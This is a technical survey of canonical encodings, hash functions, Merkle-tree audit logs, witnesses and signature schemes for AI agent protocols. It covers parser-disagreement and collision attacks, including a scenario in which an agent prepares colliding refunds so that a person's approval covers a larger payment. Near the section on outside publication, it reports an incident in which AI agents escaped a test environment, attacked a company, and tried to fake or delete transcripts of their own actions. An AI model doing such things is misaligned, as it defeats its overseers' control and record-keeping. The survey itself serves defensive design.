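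The problem with long numbers is the easiest to overlook. A double can hold every whole number up to 2⁵³ (9007199254740992), but only even numbers from there to 2⁵⁴. Suppose a shop has orders numbered 9007199254740992 and 9007199254740993. A JCS program that uses doubles produces the same bytes for both, while a payment program that reads whole numbers exactly would refund the order whose number is in the text. Approval for one order would then also cover the other. PCM rejects whole numbers beyond ±(2⁵³ − 1), and Rundgren and colleagues recommend sending numbers outside that range as strings.

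Gao and Clark (2026), in *Same Data, Different Bytes*, use a more general check. After canonicalising the data, their program parses the output and compares every number with the original, using exact decimal arithmetic. For the long order number, the output ends in 992 and the input in 993, so the program reports a loss of precision and stops. The value 0.1 passes because JCS writes it back as `0.1`, even though no double equals 0.1 exactly.

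Guan considers only a number's value, so `1` and `1.0` are equivalent. Ghosh requires a whole-number field to contain a number written as a whole number. PCM would therefore reject the `1.2e4` in agent A's draft, even though JCS converts it to 12000 and the signature would be valid. Ghosh's rule is harder to implement in JavaScript because the standard parser normally gives the program the same number for `12000` and `12000.0`, so a verifier would have to examine the original text.

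Designs also differ on missing values. The first record in one of Farley's chains must leave out the link to a previous record, whereas PCM's first grant in a chain must include `"parent": null`. Either convention works if everyone follows it. A more serious problem arises when software between client and server adds a field the client left out. Guan lets a client choose which top-level fields to protect, and the protected data includes a list of the chosen fields that were absent. If someone adds one of them later, the digest no longer matches.

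JCS deliberately leaves Unicode characters unchanged. Gao and Clark convert all text to a standard form called NFC before applying JCS, and they reject an object if the conversion makes two of its field names identical. Ghosh allows only ASCII characters in host names. An earlier draft of PCM relied on a conversion standard that drops one obscure character, so a look-alike address could be accepted as proof of contact with `example.com`.

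### When two programs read the same bytes differently

Even if everyone agrees on the bytes, two programs can interpret them differently. Ghosh argues that a protocol is then only as strong as its most permissive verifier, because an attacker can look for the verifier that accepts a given message. PCM addresses this with what Ghosh calls a strict reading. For each kind of field, the specification lists the programs likely to read it and defines a simple set of inputs that they all interpret the same way. Anything outside that set counts as unreadable.

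The outcome depends on whether the sender can fix the spelling. A sender can't change a web address that a tool has already fetched, so a claim about an unreadable address is "unproven", meaning the receiver has only the sender's word for it. A claim fails if text the sender wrote into it, such as the name of a test command, breaks the rule.

The cases that shaped these rules came from ordinary, widely used software:

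| Input | How readers differ | PCM's rule |
|---|---|---|
| the address `0127.0.0.1` | some software treats the leading zero as a sign of base 8 and reads 87.0.0.1, while macOS connects to 127.0.0.1 | four decimal numbers without leading zeros |
| a web address with a backslash in the host part | a browser and a general-purpose parser pick different hosts | both readings must agree |
| a test command with unusual quotation marks | a Python library sees one command, while the system shell runs two | plain words only |
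| base64, a way of writing binary data as text, with leftover bits set | lenient decoders accept several texts for the same data | exactly one accepted text |
| a dot in a text pattern | Python and JavaScript exclude different line-break characters | list the excluded characters |

Ghosh's benchmark exposed the first of these. A tool on a Mac connected to 127.0.0.1, the machine's own address, and PCM wrongly certified that it had reached 87.0.0.1. PCM accepted seven false messages for this reason. Under the new rule, such claims are unproven.

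The benchmark also compared the verifier in Ghosh's reference software with a separate program of about 1,200 lines that shares no code with it. On the first full run, the two gave different verdicts on 5 of 879 messages, and all five contained numbers like `1e400`. Ghosh then made both verifiers reject any number too large for a double and added 47 messages to test this and other fixes. Both gave the same verdict, for the same general reason, on all 926 messages in the final set.

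Both also pass PCM's 187 conformance vectors, which are sample messages that each have a required result. A verifier must reject 110 of them, accept 30, accept 46 with a warning that something is unproven, and refuse to read one. Most of the samples are bad or doubtful, so a lenient verifier fails quickly.

This is good evidence that the specification is precise, but both programs run in Python, so the test could not have revealed problems like the one with `12000.0` in JavaScript. A third verifier, written in another language by another team, would be a stronger test.

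Because PCM is strict, it rejected 18 of the benchmark's 35 true messages with unusual spellings and marked another 12 as unproven. The rejected messages included amounts written as `12000.0` and text that began with a byte-order mark, an invisible character that some editors add. But PCM also accepted none of the 96 false messages that relied on encoding tricks, while a receiver that checked only the signing service's signature accepted 71 of them. For payments this is clearly a good trade, since an honest sender can usually correct the spelling and try again.

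### The 2025 SAML login flaws

A similar problem affected software that companies use for staff logins. Under SAML, a standard for single sign-on, an identity provider sends a website a signed XML document that names the user. GitHub's *Sign in as anyone* describes two critical flaws in ruby-saml, a library that reads these documents. Anyone with one valid signature from an organisation could log in as any of its users.

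A typical SAML document contains a statement about the user, a digest of that statement and a signature over a block that includes the digest. A verifier has to confirm that the statement matches the digest and that the signature covers the same digest. But ruby-saml used two XML parsers, and GitHub Security Lab explains that the same query could return a different part of the document in each. The library could therefore compare the statement with one digest and check the signature on another, so both checks could pass even though the signature did not cover the statement's digest.

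Canonicalisation didn't help because the library applied it correctly but to the wrong part. GitHub points out that the library would have been safe even with two parsers if it had taken the digest from the block whose signature it verified. Once a program has verified something, every later step should use only the verified part. In the refund example, B's verifier should pass the checked object directly to the payment code. If the payment code parses the original message again, it may get a different object from the one the verifier checked.

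Maintainers released a fix on 12 March 2025, about four months after GitHub's report. GitHub knew of no reliable way to tell whether someone had exploited the flaws, and could only advise companies to look for logins from unexpected places. Parser disagreements are typically hard to detect afterwards because the verifier's log shows a successful check, so an investigator needs the original message to see what happened.

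Rundgren and colleagues expect JCS to avoid the problems of XML signatures because JSON has no namespaces or default values and its canonicalisation rules are much simpler. That is fair for canonicalisation, but the SAML flaws arose in parsing, and JSON parsers also disagree, for example on `1e400`.

### The Nomad bridge and the meaning of zero

The most expensive example here involved a stored value that had two meanings. Nomad ran a bridge, software that moves tokens between blockchains. Before paying out, its contract checked that someone had proved the incoming message genuine. According to Brömme, the contract first looked up the root digest under which the message had been proved, and then the time from which that root counted as confirmed.

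On Ethereum and similar blockchains, looking up an entry that nobody has written returns zero rather than an error. An upgrade to Nomad's contract on 21 June 2022 gave the zero root a confirmation time that had already passed. From then on, when the contract looked up a message that nobody had proved, it got the zero root, treated that root as confirmed, and accepted the message. Thefts began on 1 August, and Nomad lost more than $190 million.

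The code violated the uniqueness condition because one value stood for both "nobody has proved this" and "confirmed". Brömme proposes a separate confirmation marker that the zero value can never have, but does not claim that this alone would have prevented the loss. Auditors had reported a closely related problem on 9 June and rated it low risk, and a test with an unknown message would have exposed the fault.

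The same mistake is easy to make in an agent protocol. Suppose a function returns an empty string when it finds no approval, and a configuration file happens to list the empty string as an approved identifier. Every request without an approval would then pass. A designer should represent "missing" with a value that can't appear in any list of valid identifiers, and should test each lookup with an identifier that doesn't exist.

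### How much difference a check should tolerate

A check that is too strict about bytes can fail when nothing important has changed. For example, an agent may rewrite 34 as 34.0 when it passes a dataset on. An ordinary checksum then no longer matches, and the receiver can't tell this from tampering. Gao and Clark tested a canonical identifier for such data, built from exact decimal numbers, NFC text, JCS and SHA-256.

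Gao and Clark worked with DataFacts, a system that publishes descriptions and checksums of datasets for agents. Its existing checksum ignores field order and extra spaces, but it changes when a number or an accented letter is encoded differently. They took 36 pieces of JSON data and had agents check forwarded copies against the owner's record before using them. Some copies were equivalent to the original, and others had real changes. In a third group, the agent couldn't reach the owner's record, so the right response was to decline to decide. The agents ran on six models, three GPT and three Claude, and repeated each task three times, giving 648 trials for each figure below.

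| Correct outcome | General tools only | With the existing checksum | With the canonical identifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept an equivalent copy and answer a question from it | 18.4% | 28.5% | 98.8% |
| Reject an altered copy, with evidence | 65.9% | 93.8% | 97.4% |
| Decline to decide without the owner's record | 99.2% | 99.5% | 99.5% |

Nearly all the new identifier's benefit over the existing checksum came from no longer blocking good data, because the checksum already caught most alterations. Without the identifier, Claude Opus 5.5 got every equivalent copy wrong, which is understandable because a mismatch was its only evidence.

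Gao and Clark chose re-encodings that their method was designed to handle, so the size of the gain is weak evidence of how often real agents rewrite data in these ways. The agents also made the final decision in this experiment. Where money is at stake, ordinary software can compare the two identifiers without involving the model.

Any rule of this kind involves judging which differences matter. Gao and Clark treat 21.5 and 21.500 as the same number. This would suit an invoice, but a laboratory might use the extra zeros to show how precise a measurement was.

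### Policy files and the manifest

A record often needs to identify the policy under which somebody made a decision. Farley forbids doing this by joining all the policy files and hashing the result, because joining them loses the boundaries between files. Two files containing `ab` and `c` give the same text, and therefore the same hash, as two files containing `a` and `bc`.

Suppose an organisation keeps its production rules in one file and its test rules in the next, and hashes the two files joined together. Someone moves the line that blocks refunds over $200 from the end of the production file to the start of the test file. Production now allows large refunds, but the joined text is the same, so the digest is too. An auditor relying on the digest would conclude that the policy had not changed. Putting a separator between the files doesn't solve the problem, because a file might contain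 the separator.

Farley's solution is a manifest, a short list of the files and their digests:

```
{
  "construction": "acta-policy-digest-v1",
  "engine": "cedar",
  "files": [
    { "name": "production.cedar", "sha256": "..." },
    { "name": "test.cedar", "sha256": "..." }
  ]
}
```

The software hashes the exact bytes of each file separately, lists the file names and hashes in a manifest sorted by name, serialises the manifest with JCS and hashes the result. Moving a line from one file to another now changes two entries, and therefore the final digest. Renaming a file also changes the digest, but reading the directory in a different order does not.

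The issuer should also publish the files and the method so an outsider can recompute the digest. Farley observes that a digest is only a label if the method for constructing it is unpublished. Even a correct digest shows only which policy the record names, so before acting, a verifier must also check that this policy is still in force.

### Why a verifier should reject and not repair

Brömme argues that a verifier should not repair data that already has a signature, for example by resolving a duplicate field, correcting an odd number or tidying up malformed text. Programmers often make software accept imperfect input, but repairing signed data hides the fact that two forms exist and lets the second keep circulating as if it were valid. With duplicate fields, repair also means guessing which value the signer intended.

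PCM's rule for base64 shows how a harmless-looking repair can spread. A grant includes its own signature, written in base64, and a later grant in the chain identifies it by the digest of its complete text. If a verifier ignored leftover bits in the base64, the same grant could appear in several versions, all with valid signatures but each with a different digest. Ghosh therefore accepts only one spelling. (Some signature schemes also allow two valid forms of the signature itself, a separate problem that belongs with the choice of scheme.)

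Before signing, nobody has committed to any bytes yet, so the signing service can safely convert text to NFC, sort a list or rewrite a number. Ideally it does this before it shows the request to Alice, so that she approves the final version.

Most protocols that use JCS accept extra spaces and any order of fields. Rundgren and colleagues say that such schemes don't usually need the received text to be canonical. This is safe as long as the receiver, after parsing, uses only the parsed object or its canonical bytes, including for its log and its memory of past messages. A stricter option is to canonicalise the received message and refuse it unless the result matches the received bytes exactly, which adds only one comparison. Binary Canonical Serialization, a format from the Diem cryptocurrency project, has this strictness built in. For example, its decoder rejects a length that takes up more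 bytes than necessary.

### Choosing a scheme

The main alternative to a canonical form is to sign the original bytes and parse only those. In JSON Web Signature (JWS), a common web standard, the sender encodes the payload as base64 text and signs that text. The receiver checks the signature first, then decodes and parses exactly what was signed. This takes the canonicalisation code out of the trusted computing base, but the parser stays in because two programs could still parse a duplicate field differently.

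Signing the original bytes has practical drawbacks. The payload isn't readable in a log without decoding, and everyone must keep the exact bytes for as long as they want to verify them. A database that parses JSON and writes it out again may change the bytes, so that the signature no longer verifies. Two systems that describe the same action independently will also rarely produce identical bytes. Farley aims for two policy engines to arrive at the same identifier for an action without communicating, which requires a canonical form.

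With JCS, the data stays readable and anyone with the parsed object can rebuild the signed bytes, but the trusted computing base must also include a strict parser and a routine for writing numbers. Rundgren and colleagues leave the routine out of their document because it is complex, and refer readers to the JavaScript standard and Google's V8 engine. It makes sense to use an established library for the routine and test it against their published sample values.

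Deterministic CBOR is a binary alternative. CBOR stores much the same kinds of data as JSON, but also handles raw bytes and large integers directly. According to Brömme, one deterministic profile gives equal numbers a single encoding and requires a standard Unicode form, which covers two of the hard inputs above. Researchers have formally verified parsers for CBOR. However, people can't read CBOR without a tool, and most agent software uses JSON, so converting between the two would need its own rules.

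Signing the original bytes is probably the best default for grants and approvals, which one service signs and others only check, because it needs the least code. JCS suits records that databases and other tools will store and rewrite. Deterministic CBOR is worth considering for a new system where one team controls both ends.

None of these schemes knows what an application will later treat as equal. Brömme suggests five questions for a reviewer:

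1. Exactly which bytes does the system sign, hash or use to recognise repeats?
2. When does the application later treat two values as the same?
3. Does that always mean that their bytes are the same?
4. If not, is there a standard form that someone has specified and implemented?
5. Does the system apply that form before it signs or hashes?

For example, a grant might name a supplier as "Acme", while the payment software ignores capital letters and also accepts "ACME". The two names produce different bytes, so a check for repeated payments that compares digests would treat them as different suppliers. Lists cause a similar problem because JCS preserves their order. Rearranging a list of permitted tools changes its digest, even when the order means nothing. Farley avoids this by sorting an action's list of required permissions before applying JCS.

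It also helps to plan for a mistake in the rule itself. PCM puts a version number in each message and ties it to the label in the signed bytes, so a new rule can't silently change the meaning of old signatures. An operator who keeps the original text of each message can run a corrected verifier over the whole archive and list the messages whose verdict changes. Without the original text, the operator can't tell whether an accepted message contained a duplicate field or a number that the parser rounded.

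## Hashing records and linking them into a log

Once everyone agrees on a record's bytes, software can use the digest of those bytes to stand for the record. A grant can identify a policy by its digest, a log can link thousands of records, and a record can commit someone to a confidential value without revealing it. These uses rely on different properties of the hash function, some of which are much easier to break than others.

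### Three properties of a hash function

Cryptographers distinguish three properties of a hash function H:

- Preimage resistance: given only a digest d, nobody can feasibly find an input x with H(x) = d.
- Second-preimage resistance: given an input x, nobody can feasibly find a different input with the same digest.
- Collision resistance: nobody can feasibly find any two different inputs with the same digest.

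An attacker looking for a preimage or second preimage has a fixed target. Each trial matches an n-bit digest with probability 1/2ⁿ, so the search takes about 2ⁿ trials. An attacker looking for a collision can use any two inputs with the same digest. After q trials there are about q²/2 pairs, so a match becomes likely once q reaches about 2^(n/2). For the same reason, 23 people are enough for an even chance that two share a birthday. With SHA-256's 256-bit digests, a collision takes about 2¹²⁸ trials, as stated earlier, and a preimage takes about 2²⁵⁶.

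The hash property a use requires depends on who wrote the input. If Alice wrote a policy, an outsider who wants to substitute another with the same hash must find a second preimage. Someone who writes a document for Alice to approve can prepare two versions in advance, so they need only a collision. Agents write many of the requests that people approve, so designers should normally work from the collision-resistance figure.

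| Use of the digest | What an attacker would do | Property needed | Trials with SHA-256 | Trials with 64 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a policy that a trusted person wrote | substitute another policy | second-preimage resistance | 2²⁵⁶ | 2⁶⁴ |
| Approving a document that someone else wrote | prepare two versions with one digest | collision resistance | 2¹²⁸ | 2³² |
| Logging a record that contains an agent's text | prepare two versions with one digest | collision resistance | 2¹²⁸ | 2³² |
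| Hiding an argument | work back from the digest | preimage resistance, and a value that is hard to guess | 2²⁵⁶ | 2⁶⁴ |

### What a collision would do to the refund

PCM signs whole messages and grants, so a SHA-256 collision doesn't let anyone move a signature from one grant to another. But a PCM message can also carry proof that a person approved a call with exact arguments, and Ghosh's design for this depends on collision resistance. The signing service hashes the tool name and arguments, seals the digest with a random secret, and logs only the seal. To prove the approval, the agent reveals the arguments and the secret, and the receiver recomputes the seal.

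Suppose each refund request includes a request number that the agent chooses, and agent A can find collisions:

1. A writes many versions of a $120 refund and many versions of a $12,000 refund, changing only the request number. It hashes them until a version from each group has the same digest.
2. A submits the $120 version. Alice approves it, and the service logs the seal.
3. A asks B for $12,000 and reveals the $12,000 version as the arguments Alice approved. The digest is the same, so the seal matches.

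B pays $12,000. Every signature is genuine, but the log holds only the seal, so an auditor can't tell from the log which version Alice saw.

With SHA-256, step 1 is computationally infeasible. PCM hashes the arguments before it mixes in the secret, so the secret gives no protection against a colliding pair that A prepared earlier. A small design change, applying the keyed hash directly to the arguments, would add a further margin of security. A would have to submit its request before it learned the secret, and would then need something like a second preimage, which would take about 2²⁵⁶ trials.

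### Digests that someone has cut short

Programmers sometimes shorten digests to make them easier to read. According to Farley, early software for the signed decision receipts cut policy digests to 16 hexadecimal characters, or 64 bits.

An employee who writes policies could exploit this by drafting a strict policy for reviewers and a permissive one for production, then varying the comments in both until a version of each has the same short digest. This takes about 2³² versions of each policy, or 8.6 billion hashes in total, which one computer could calculate in about 15 minutes at ten million hashes per second. The policy digest in every later record would then match both policies.

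Matching the 64-bit hash of a policy that someone else wrote takes about 2⁶⁴ trials. A thousand graphics processors, each computing ten billion hashes per second, would need about three weeks, so 64 bits is also too short to prevent this attack.

Farley now requires the full digest with the prefix `sha256:` and advises verifiers to treat the old short values as labels, not as evidence. Programs can display a short digest as long as they always compare the full one.

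### How MD5 and SHA-1 fell, and where SHA-256 stands

Collisions broke both MD5 and SHA-1. MD5 has 128-bit digests, so finding a collision should take about 2⁶⁴ trials, but in 2005 Xiaoyun Wang and Hongbo Yu published a much faster method. In 2008 a team including Marc Stevens used an MD5 collision to obtain a certificate that let them vouch for any website. A commercial certificate authority had signed a harmless certificate with the same digest, so its signature was valid for both. The team had to predict the serial number the authority would put in the harmless certificate, so an unpredictable number near the start of that certificate would have stopped them.

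Stevens and others produced the first SHA-1 collision in 2017. In 2020 Gaëtan Leurent and Thomas Peyrin produced a chosen-prefix collision, in which the attacker starts with two different texts and adds data to each until the digests match. This kind is more dangerous for approvals because one text can approve a small refund and the other a large one.

Preimages have proved much harder to find than collisions. *Dual-Syncopation Meet-in-the-Middle Attacks* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) improved the preimage attack on full MD5, but the attack remains theoretical. It is therefore still difficult to find another document that matches an honest document's old MD5 digest, even though MD5 is useless for documents that an attacker helped to write.

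SHA-256 processes each block of data in 64 steps, and researchers measure progress by attacking versions with fewer steps. The collision record stood at 31 steps for more than a decade, then rose to 39 in 2026. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing Collision Attacks on SHA-2 to 39 Steps*, reached 38 steps. Porechna, Benisek and colleagues (2026), in *Free State Words, Claws and Lists*, then found an attack on 39 steps that needs only one mebibyte of memory. They also list the best earlier results:

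| Steps of SHA-256 | Estimated cost of a collision | Has anyone found one? |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | 2^58.1 | yes |
| 37 | 2^79.1 | no |
| 38 | 2^90.9 | no |
| 39 | 2^98.7 | no |
| 64 (the full function) | 2¹²⁸ | no |

The units differ slightly between rows, and the 39-step figure combines measurements of the attack's parts because nobody can run the whole attack. Guo and colleagues have theoretical preimage attacks on up to 47 steps, but the practical ones in *Practical Preimages for 19- and 20-Step SHA-256 with Standard Padding* (2026) reach only 20.

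Nobody has published an attack on the full SHA-256 function that beats brute force, so it remains a sound choice for new records. But attacks on reduced versions advanced by eight steps in a year after a long standstill, and an operator who keeps logs for decades may well have to replace the function. This is a good reason to store the hash function's name with every digest.

Farley notes that Grover's algorithm, a quantum search method, would cut a preimage search on SHA-256 to about 2¹²⁸ steps, which is still infeasible. A known quantum algorithm could in theory find a collision in only about 2⁸⁵ steps, but it would also need a quantum-readable memory with about 2⁸⁵ entries. Farley concludes that the known quantum methods offer no practical gain for collisions.

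### Hiding values that people can guess

Preimage resistance hides a value only if there are too many possible values to try. Suppose a record contains the plain SHA-256 digest of a refund's arguments. Refunds go up to $200, which gives 20,000 possible amounts in cents, and the shop has a million orders. At ten million hashes per second, anyone who holds the record can try all 20 billion combinations in about half an hour and see which one matches.

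The usual remedy is a salt, a random value that software hashes together with the hidden value. Farley requires a separate salt of at least 16 bytes for each hidden field and recommends 32. To show an auditor one field, the holder reveals its value and its salt, and the other fields stay hidden. The hash also covers the field's name, so nobody can pass off a hidden "requested amount" as the "approved amount".

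*A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026) instead lets an operator protect guessable values with a keyed hash, using one secret key per customer. (SCITT is an IETF architecture for logs that outsiders can check.) This avoids storing thousands of salts, but the same arguments always produce the same digest, so a reader can see when they repeat. An auditor who has to check one value also needs the key, and can then guess at all the others. PCM's fresh 32-byte secret for each call avoids both problems.

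Salts need careful storage because nobody can prove what a digest stood for once its salt is gone. This also lets a shop erase a customer's personal data on request by deleting the value and its salt, without changing the log.

### Hash chains

The simplest way to link records is a hash chain like AIGA's, in which each record contains the digest of the one before it. Someone who edits record 2 has to update the copy of its digest in record 3, which changes record 3's own digest, and so on to the end of the log. Anyone who kept the old final digest can detect the change.

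A chain protects only the bytes that go into the hash. Microsoft's *AGT Audit and Compliance Specification* covers the logs of its Agent Governance Toolkit. In version 1.0, the hash of each entry includes nine fields, among them the agent, the action and the outcome. It leaves out the argument digest, the approver's identity and the policy version. Someone with access to the stored log could therefore replace one approver with another, and every link would still verify. Microsoft warns implementers not to rely on the omitted fields and plans to add them to the hash in version 1.1. It kept the old list so that existing logs would still verify.

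Farley hashes the entire record, including its signature. If the operator signs the same content again, perhaps after changing keys, the digest changes and the re-signing is visible in the chain.

Checking one record in a hash chain is slow because a verifier needs every record between that record and a digest the verifier already trusts. Toraman requires the whole chain from the first record, so checking one approval in a log of a million entries means processing all of them.

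### Merkle trees

A Merkle tree makes the same check short. For a log of four records, the service computes the following, where H is SHA-256, `|` joins byte strings, and `00` and `01` are single bytes:

```
L1 = H(00 | record 1)      L2 = H(00 | record 2)
L3 = H(00 | record 3)      L4 = H(00 | record 4)

N12 = H(01 | L1 | L2)      N34 = H(01 | L3 | L4)

root = H(01 | N12 | N34)
```

A leaf is the digest of a single record, and a node is a digest that combines two other digests. To prove that record 3 is in the log, the service supplies an inclusion proof, which here consists of L4 and N12. The verifier hashes record 3 to get L3, combines it with L4 to get N34, combines N12 with N34, and compares the result with the root in a signed checkpoint.

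Each doubling of the log adds one digest to the proof, so a log of a million records needs a proof of 20 digests, or 640 bytes. Zhang measured proofs of 14 digests, or 448 bytes, in a PunkGo log of 10,000 records.

The `00` and `01` prefixes prevent a node from being passed off as a record. Without them, N34 would be the hash of the 64 bytes of L3 and L4 joined together. An attacker could present those 64 bytes as a record, with N12 as its proof, and the calculation would give the right root. Microsoft's specification has no such prefixes. Its entries are JSON objects, so a verifier that parses the entry and recomputes its hash would reject the fake, but a verifier that accepts the entry's hash from the sender would be fooled. A one-byte prefix removes the problem for every verifier.

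Most logs don't hold a power-of-two number of records, so programs also have to agree on the shape of the tree. Farley splits each group of records at the largest power of two below its size. In a tree of five leaves, the fifth joins directly to the node for the other four, so its proof contains one digest. Software that pads the tree to eight leaves would require three digests and reject the valid proof.

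A consistency proof shows that a log has only grown. Suppose a verifier kept the root of the four-record log, and the log now has six records. The new root is:

new root = H(01 | old root | N56)

The service supplies N56, the node for records 5 and 6, and the verifier does the calculation. If the result matches the new root, the first four records are unchanged. When the old length isn't a power of two, the proof needs a few more digests, but never more than 21 for a log of a million records.

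### Records missing from the end

A log can pass all these checks even when records are missing from its end. Suppose a log has 1,000 records, and the last three cover a refund that the operator wants to hide. The operator deletes them and presents the other 997. Every link between the remaining records is correct, and the tree built from them has a valid root.

A checkpoint exposes the deletion only if it covers at least one of the missing records and the verifier gets it from someone other than the operator. A checkpoint taken at record 990 doesn't help because a log of 997 records is a normal extension of it. The interval between outside copies therefore limits how many records the operator can delete undetected. PCM's reference software writes a checkpoint every ten seconds while the log grows, but if copies go to an outside party only once a day, the operator can still delete up to a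 day of records.

According to Toraman, a verifier that has no checkpoint, or has one whose signature it can't confirm, must report that it can't determine whether records are missing. It must not report that the log is complete or that the operator deleted anything. Otherwise anyone could discredit an honest log by supplying a faulty checkpoint with it. Toraman found that existing verifiers for the format make this mistake.

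The verifier must also check that the checkpoint's signer is responsible for that log. If the verifier accepts any trusted key, the holder of one such key could delete the latest records from someone else's log and sign a checkpoint for the shortened version. Old checkpoints stay valid indefinitely, so the verifier needs to set a maximum age.

### Different histories for different readers

An operator can also keep two versions of the log, a practice engineers call equivocation or a split history. Suppose both versions are the same up to record 997. After that, Alice's version contains the refund and the auditor's omits it. The operator signs checkpoints for both versions and only appends records to each, so Alice and the auditor both receive valid consistency proofs.

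Alice and the auditor can discover the split by comparing checkpoints. Two different roots for the same length, both with the operator's signature, prove that the operator's key signed two histories. If the lengths differ, they can ask for a consistency proof between the two checkpoints, which the operator can't produce without a hash collision. The operator also can't merge the versions later, so hiding the split means keeping Alice and the auditor from comparing checkpoints for as long as either of them checks the log.

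### Certificate Transparency and witnesses

Certificate Transparency is the largest working system that deals with this problem. Certificate authorities, which vouch for websites' keys, record the certificates they issue in public Merkle logs. Website owners and monitoring services check the logs for certificates that nobody requested. They can also ask for consistency proofs and exchange checkpoints with each other.

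Agent logs are harder to monitor this way because their records are usually private and few people have a reason to read them. A witness solves part of the problem because it never needs to see a record. The operator sends the witness each new checkpoint with a proof that it is consistent with the last checkpoint the witness signed. The witness only has to check this proof before signing.

In PCM, witnesses are optional, and each receiver decides how many of their signatures a checkpoint needs. If that number is too low, an operator can get enough signatures for two conflicting histories. For example, suppose a receiver recognises four witnesses and requires two signatures. The operator could show one history to two of the witnesses and a different history to the other two. All four would sign honestly, and both histories would have the required signatures.

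If verifiers recognise the same n witnesses and require k signatures, any two groups of k witnesses share at least 2k − n members. To split the log, the operator needs every shared witness to sign both histories. With n = 4 and k = 2, the overlap can be zero. With n = 5 and k = 4, at least three witnesses would have to cheat or lose their records of what they signed.

Witnessing requires little data, since a witness stores one checkpoint per log and a proof is at most 672 bytes for a log of a million records. The main drawback is reduced availability. If each checkpoint needs signatures from four of five witnesses, no new checkpoints can be issued when two witnesses are offline, and receivers that require fresh evidence must then refuse requests. The operator also has to find independent witnesses, so it cannot use five servers in its own data centre.

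Witnesses also limit what someone who steals the log's signing key can do. Ghosh points out that forged evidence would need a checkpoint the witnesses had signed, so the forgery either fails or creates a split that the honest service's next checkpoint exposes. PCM's messages and grants have no witness signatures, so they lack this protection.

### Publishing a commitment elsewhere

An operator can also publish the root digest somewhere it can't later edit, such as a public blockchain or another organisation's log. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) proposes this for agent records. It cites a 2026 incident in which OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research documented attempts by the agents to fake, edit or delete transcripts of their own actions.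 A digest published outside the environment would have exposed any later changes to the records it covered.

Outside publication adds fees and delay, so Brömme suggests publishing high-impact events such as approvals and payments immediately, and grouping routine records into batches, each under one Merkle root. Records that come after the latest published root have no protection yet.

Publication exposes a split only if readers all check the same place. Otherwise, an operator could publish two roots in two places and tell each reader about only one of them. The protocol should therefore name a single place and allow one root for each log length, so that readers can notice a second root.

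An auditor should also check that the digest leaves the organisation. Brömme notes that if the same party controls the outside log and the agents, readers still have to trust the operator. Microsoft's toolkit has a function for sending commitments to an outside store, but in the current preview the function sends nothing and marks the commitments "local".

### SCITT and the profile for agent records

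SCITT, short for Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust, standardises the role of the outside log. The IETF published the architecture in June 2026. Under it, an independent transparency service accepts signed statements, adds them to a log, and returns signed proofs that they are there. Toraman's profile, an individual Internet-Draft, applies this to agent records as follows:

1. The operator puts the record in a signed envelope that names the issuer and the chain the record belongs to.
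2. The transparency service checks the envelope's signature with a key it has tied to that issuer.
3. It checks the signature on the record inside, and confirms that the record belongs to the named chain.
4. It adds the statement to its log and returns an inclusion proof.

Step 3 stops someone with a valid envelope key from registering a forged record or adding a record to another chain's history. If the service can't obtain the key for the inner signature, it has to refuse the registration.

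The proof shows that the record is in the version of the log the service used to make the proof. Toraman states that this doesn't rule out a split history, because the transparency service itself could keep two versions. Someone still has to collect the service's checkpoints and compare them, and the profile doesn't assign anyone that job. A receiver that works offline and gets the proof from the sender can't detect a split.

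Registration also doesn't make a statement true. In Ghosh's test, a model of SCITT combined with signed payment mandates and signed web requests accepted 51.3% of the 712 false messages in the PCM benchmark.

The loss of privacy may be the largest drawback. The profile requires the operator to submit the whole record, not just its digest. The record leaves out prompts and tool arguments, but it includes agent names, timestamps and sometimes the name of an approver, and nobody can remove an entry later. Operators should therefore replace names with meaningless identifiers before registering records.

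The profile is also untested in practice. Toraman's own software doesn't yet produce envelopes that a transparency service would have to accept, and nobody has published a reproducible demonstration of registering one of these records with an outside service. For now, a checkpoint that several independent witnesses sign is probably more practical. It keeps the records private, and PCM already specifies how a receiver checks the signatures.

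## Signing and verifying, and replacing a weakened algorithm

Grants, messages, checkpoints and witness countersignatures all depend on a signature scheme. PCM's proofs assume that nobody can forge an Ed25519 signature. Unforgeability has an exact definition in cryptography, and it does not guarantee several properties a designer might take for granted.

### Unforgeability as a game

The definition describes a game between an attacker and a signer:

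1. The signer generates a key pair and gives the attacker the public key.
2. The attacker chooses messages, and the signer signs them. The attacker may choose each message after seeing the earlier signatures.
3. The attacker outputs a message and a signature, and wins if the signature passes verification and the signer never signed that message.

A signature scheme has existential unforgeability under chosen-message attack (EUF-CMA) if every attacker with feasible computing power, even after obtaining signatures on messages of its choice, has only a negligible probability of forging a valid signature on a new message. "Existential" means that a forgery on any new message counts, even a meaningless one.

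Step 2 gives the attacker a lot of help, but it is realistic for agents. In PCM, agent A writes the message, and the signing service signs it in A's name without checking A's claims. A hijacked agent can therefore collect signatures on thousands of texts it chooses. If the scheme is unforgeable, those signatures don't help it forge one in another agent's name.

The game also assumes that the signer follows the scheme exactly. ECDSA, the other common scheme, shows how much this can matter. Each ECDSA signature is a pair of numbers (r, s), and the signer needs a fresh secret number k to make it. If faulty software uses the same k for two messages whose digests, as numbers, are z₁ and z₂, anyone who sees both signatures can calculate the private key d:

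k = (z₁ − z₂) / (s₁ − s₂), then d = (s₁k − z₁) / r

The arithmetic is modulo n, a fixed large prime. Ed25519 derives its secret number from the private key and the message, so once the key exists, a bad random number generator can't cause this failure. ECDSA software can also derive the number this way, and a designer who has to use ECDSA should choose a library that does.

### A second valid signature

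EUF-CMA doesn't promise that a message has only one valid signature. Ed25519 and ECDSA both work with points on an elliptic curve, which software can add together and multiply by whole numbers. In ECDSA, G is a fixed point and the public key is Q = d·G. To check a signature, the verifier computes

R = (z/s)·G + (r/s)·Q

and accepts if the x-coordinate of R matches r. As Brömme explains, replacing s with n − s turns R into its mirror image, −R, which has the same x-coordinate. So (r, n − s) is also a valid signature on the same message. Anyone can do this subtraction without the private key, and it doesn't win the game because the signer did sign that message.

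If agent B recognised repeats by hashing each message together with its signature, someone could resend a refund request that B had already paid, using a second valid signature for the same message. The hash would be different, so B would treat the request as new and pay it again.

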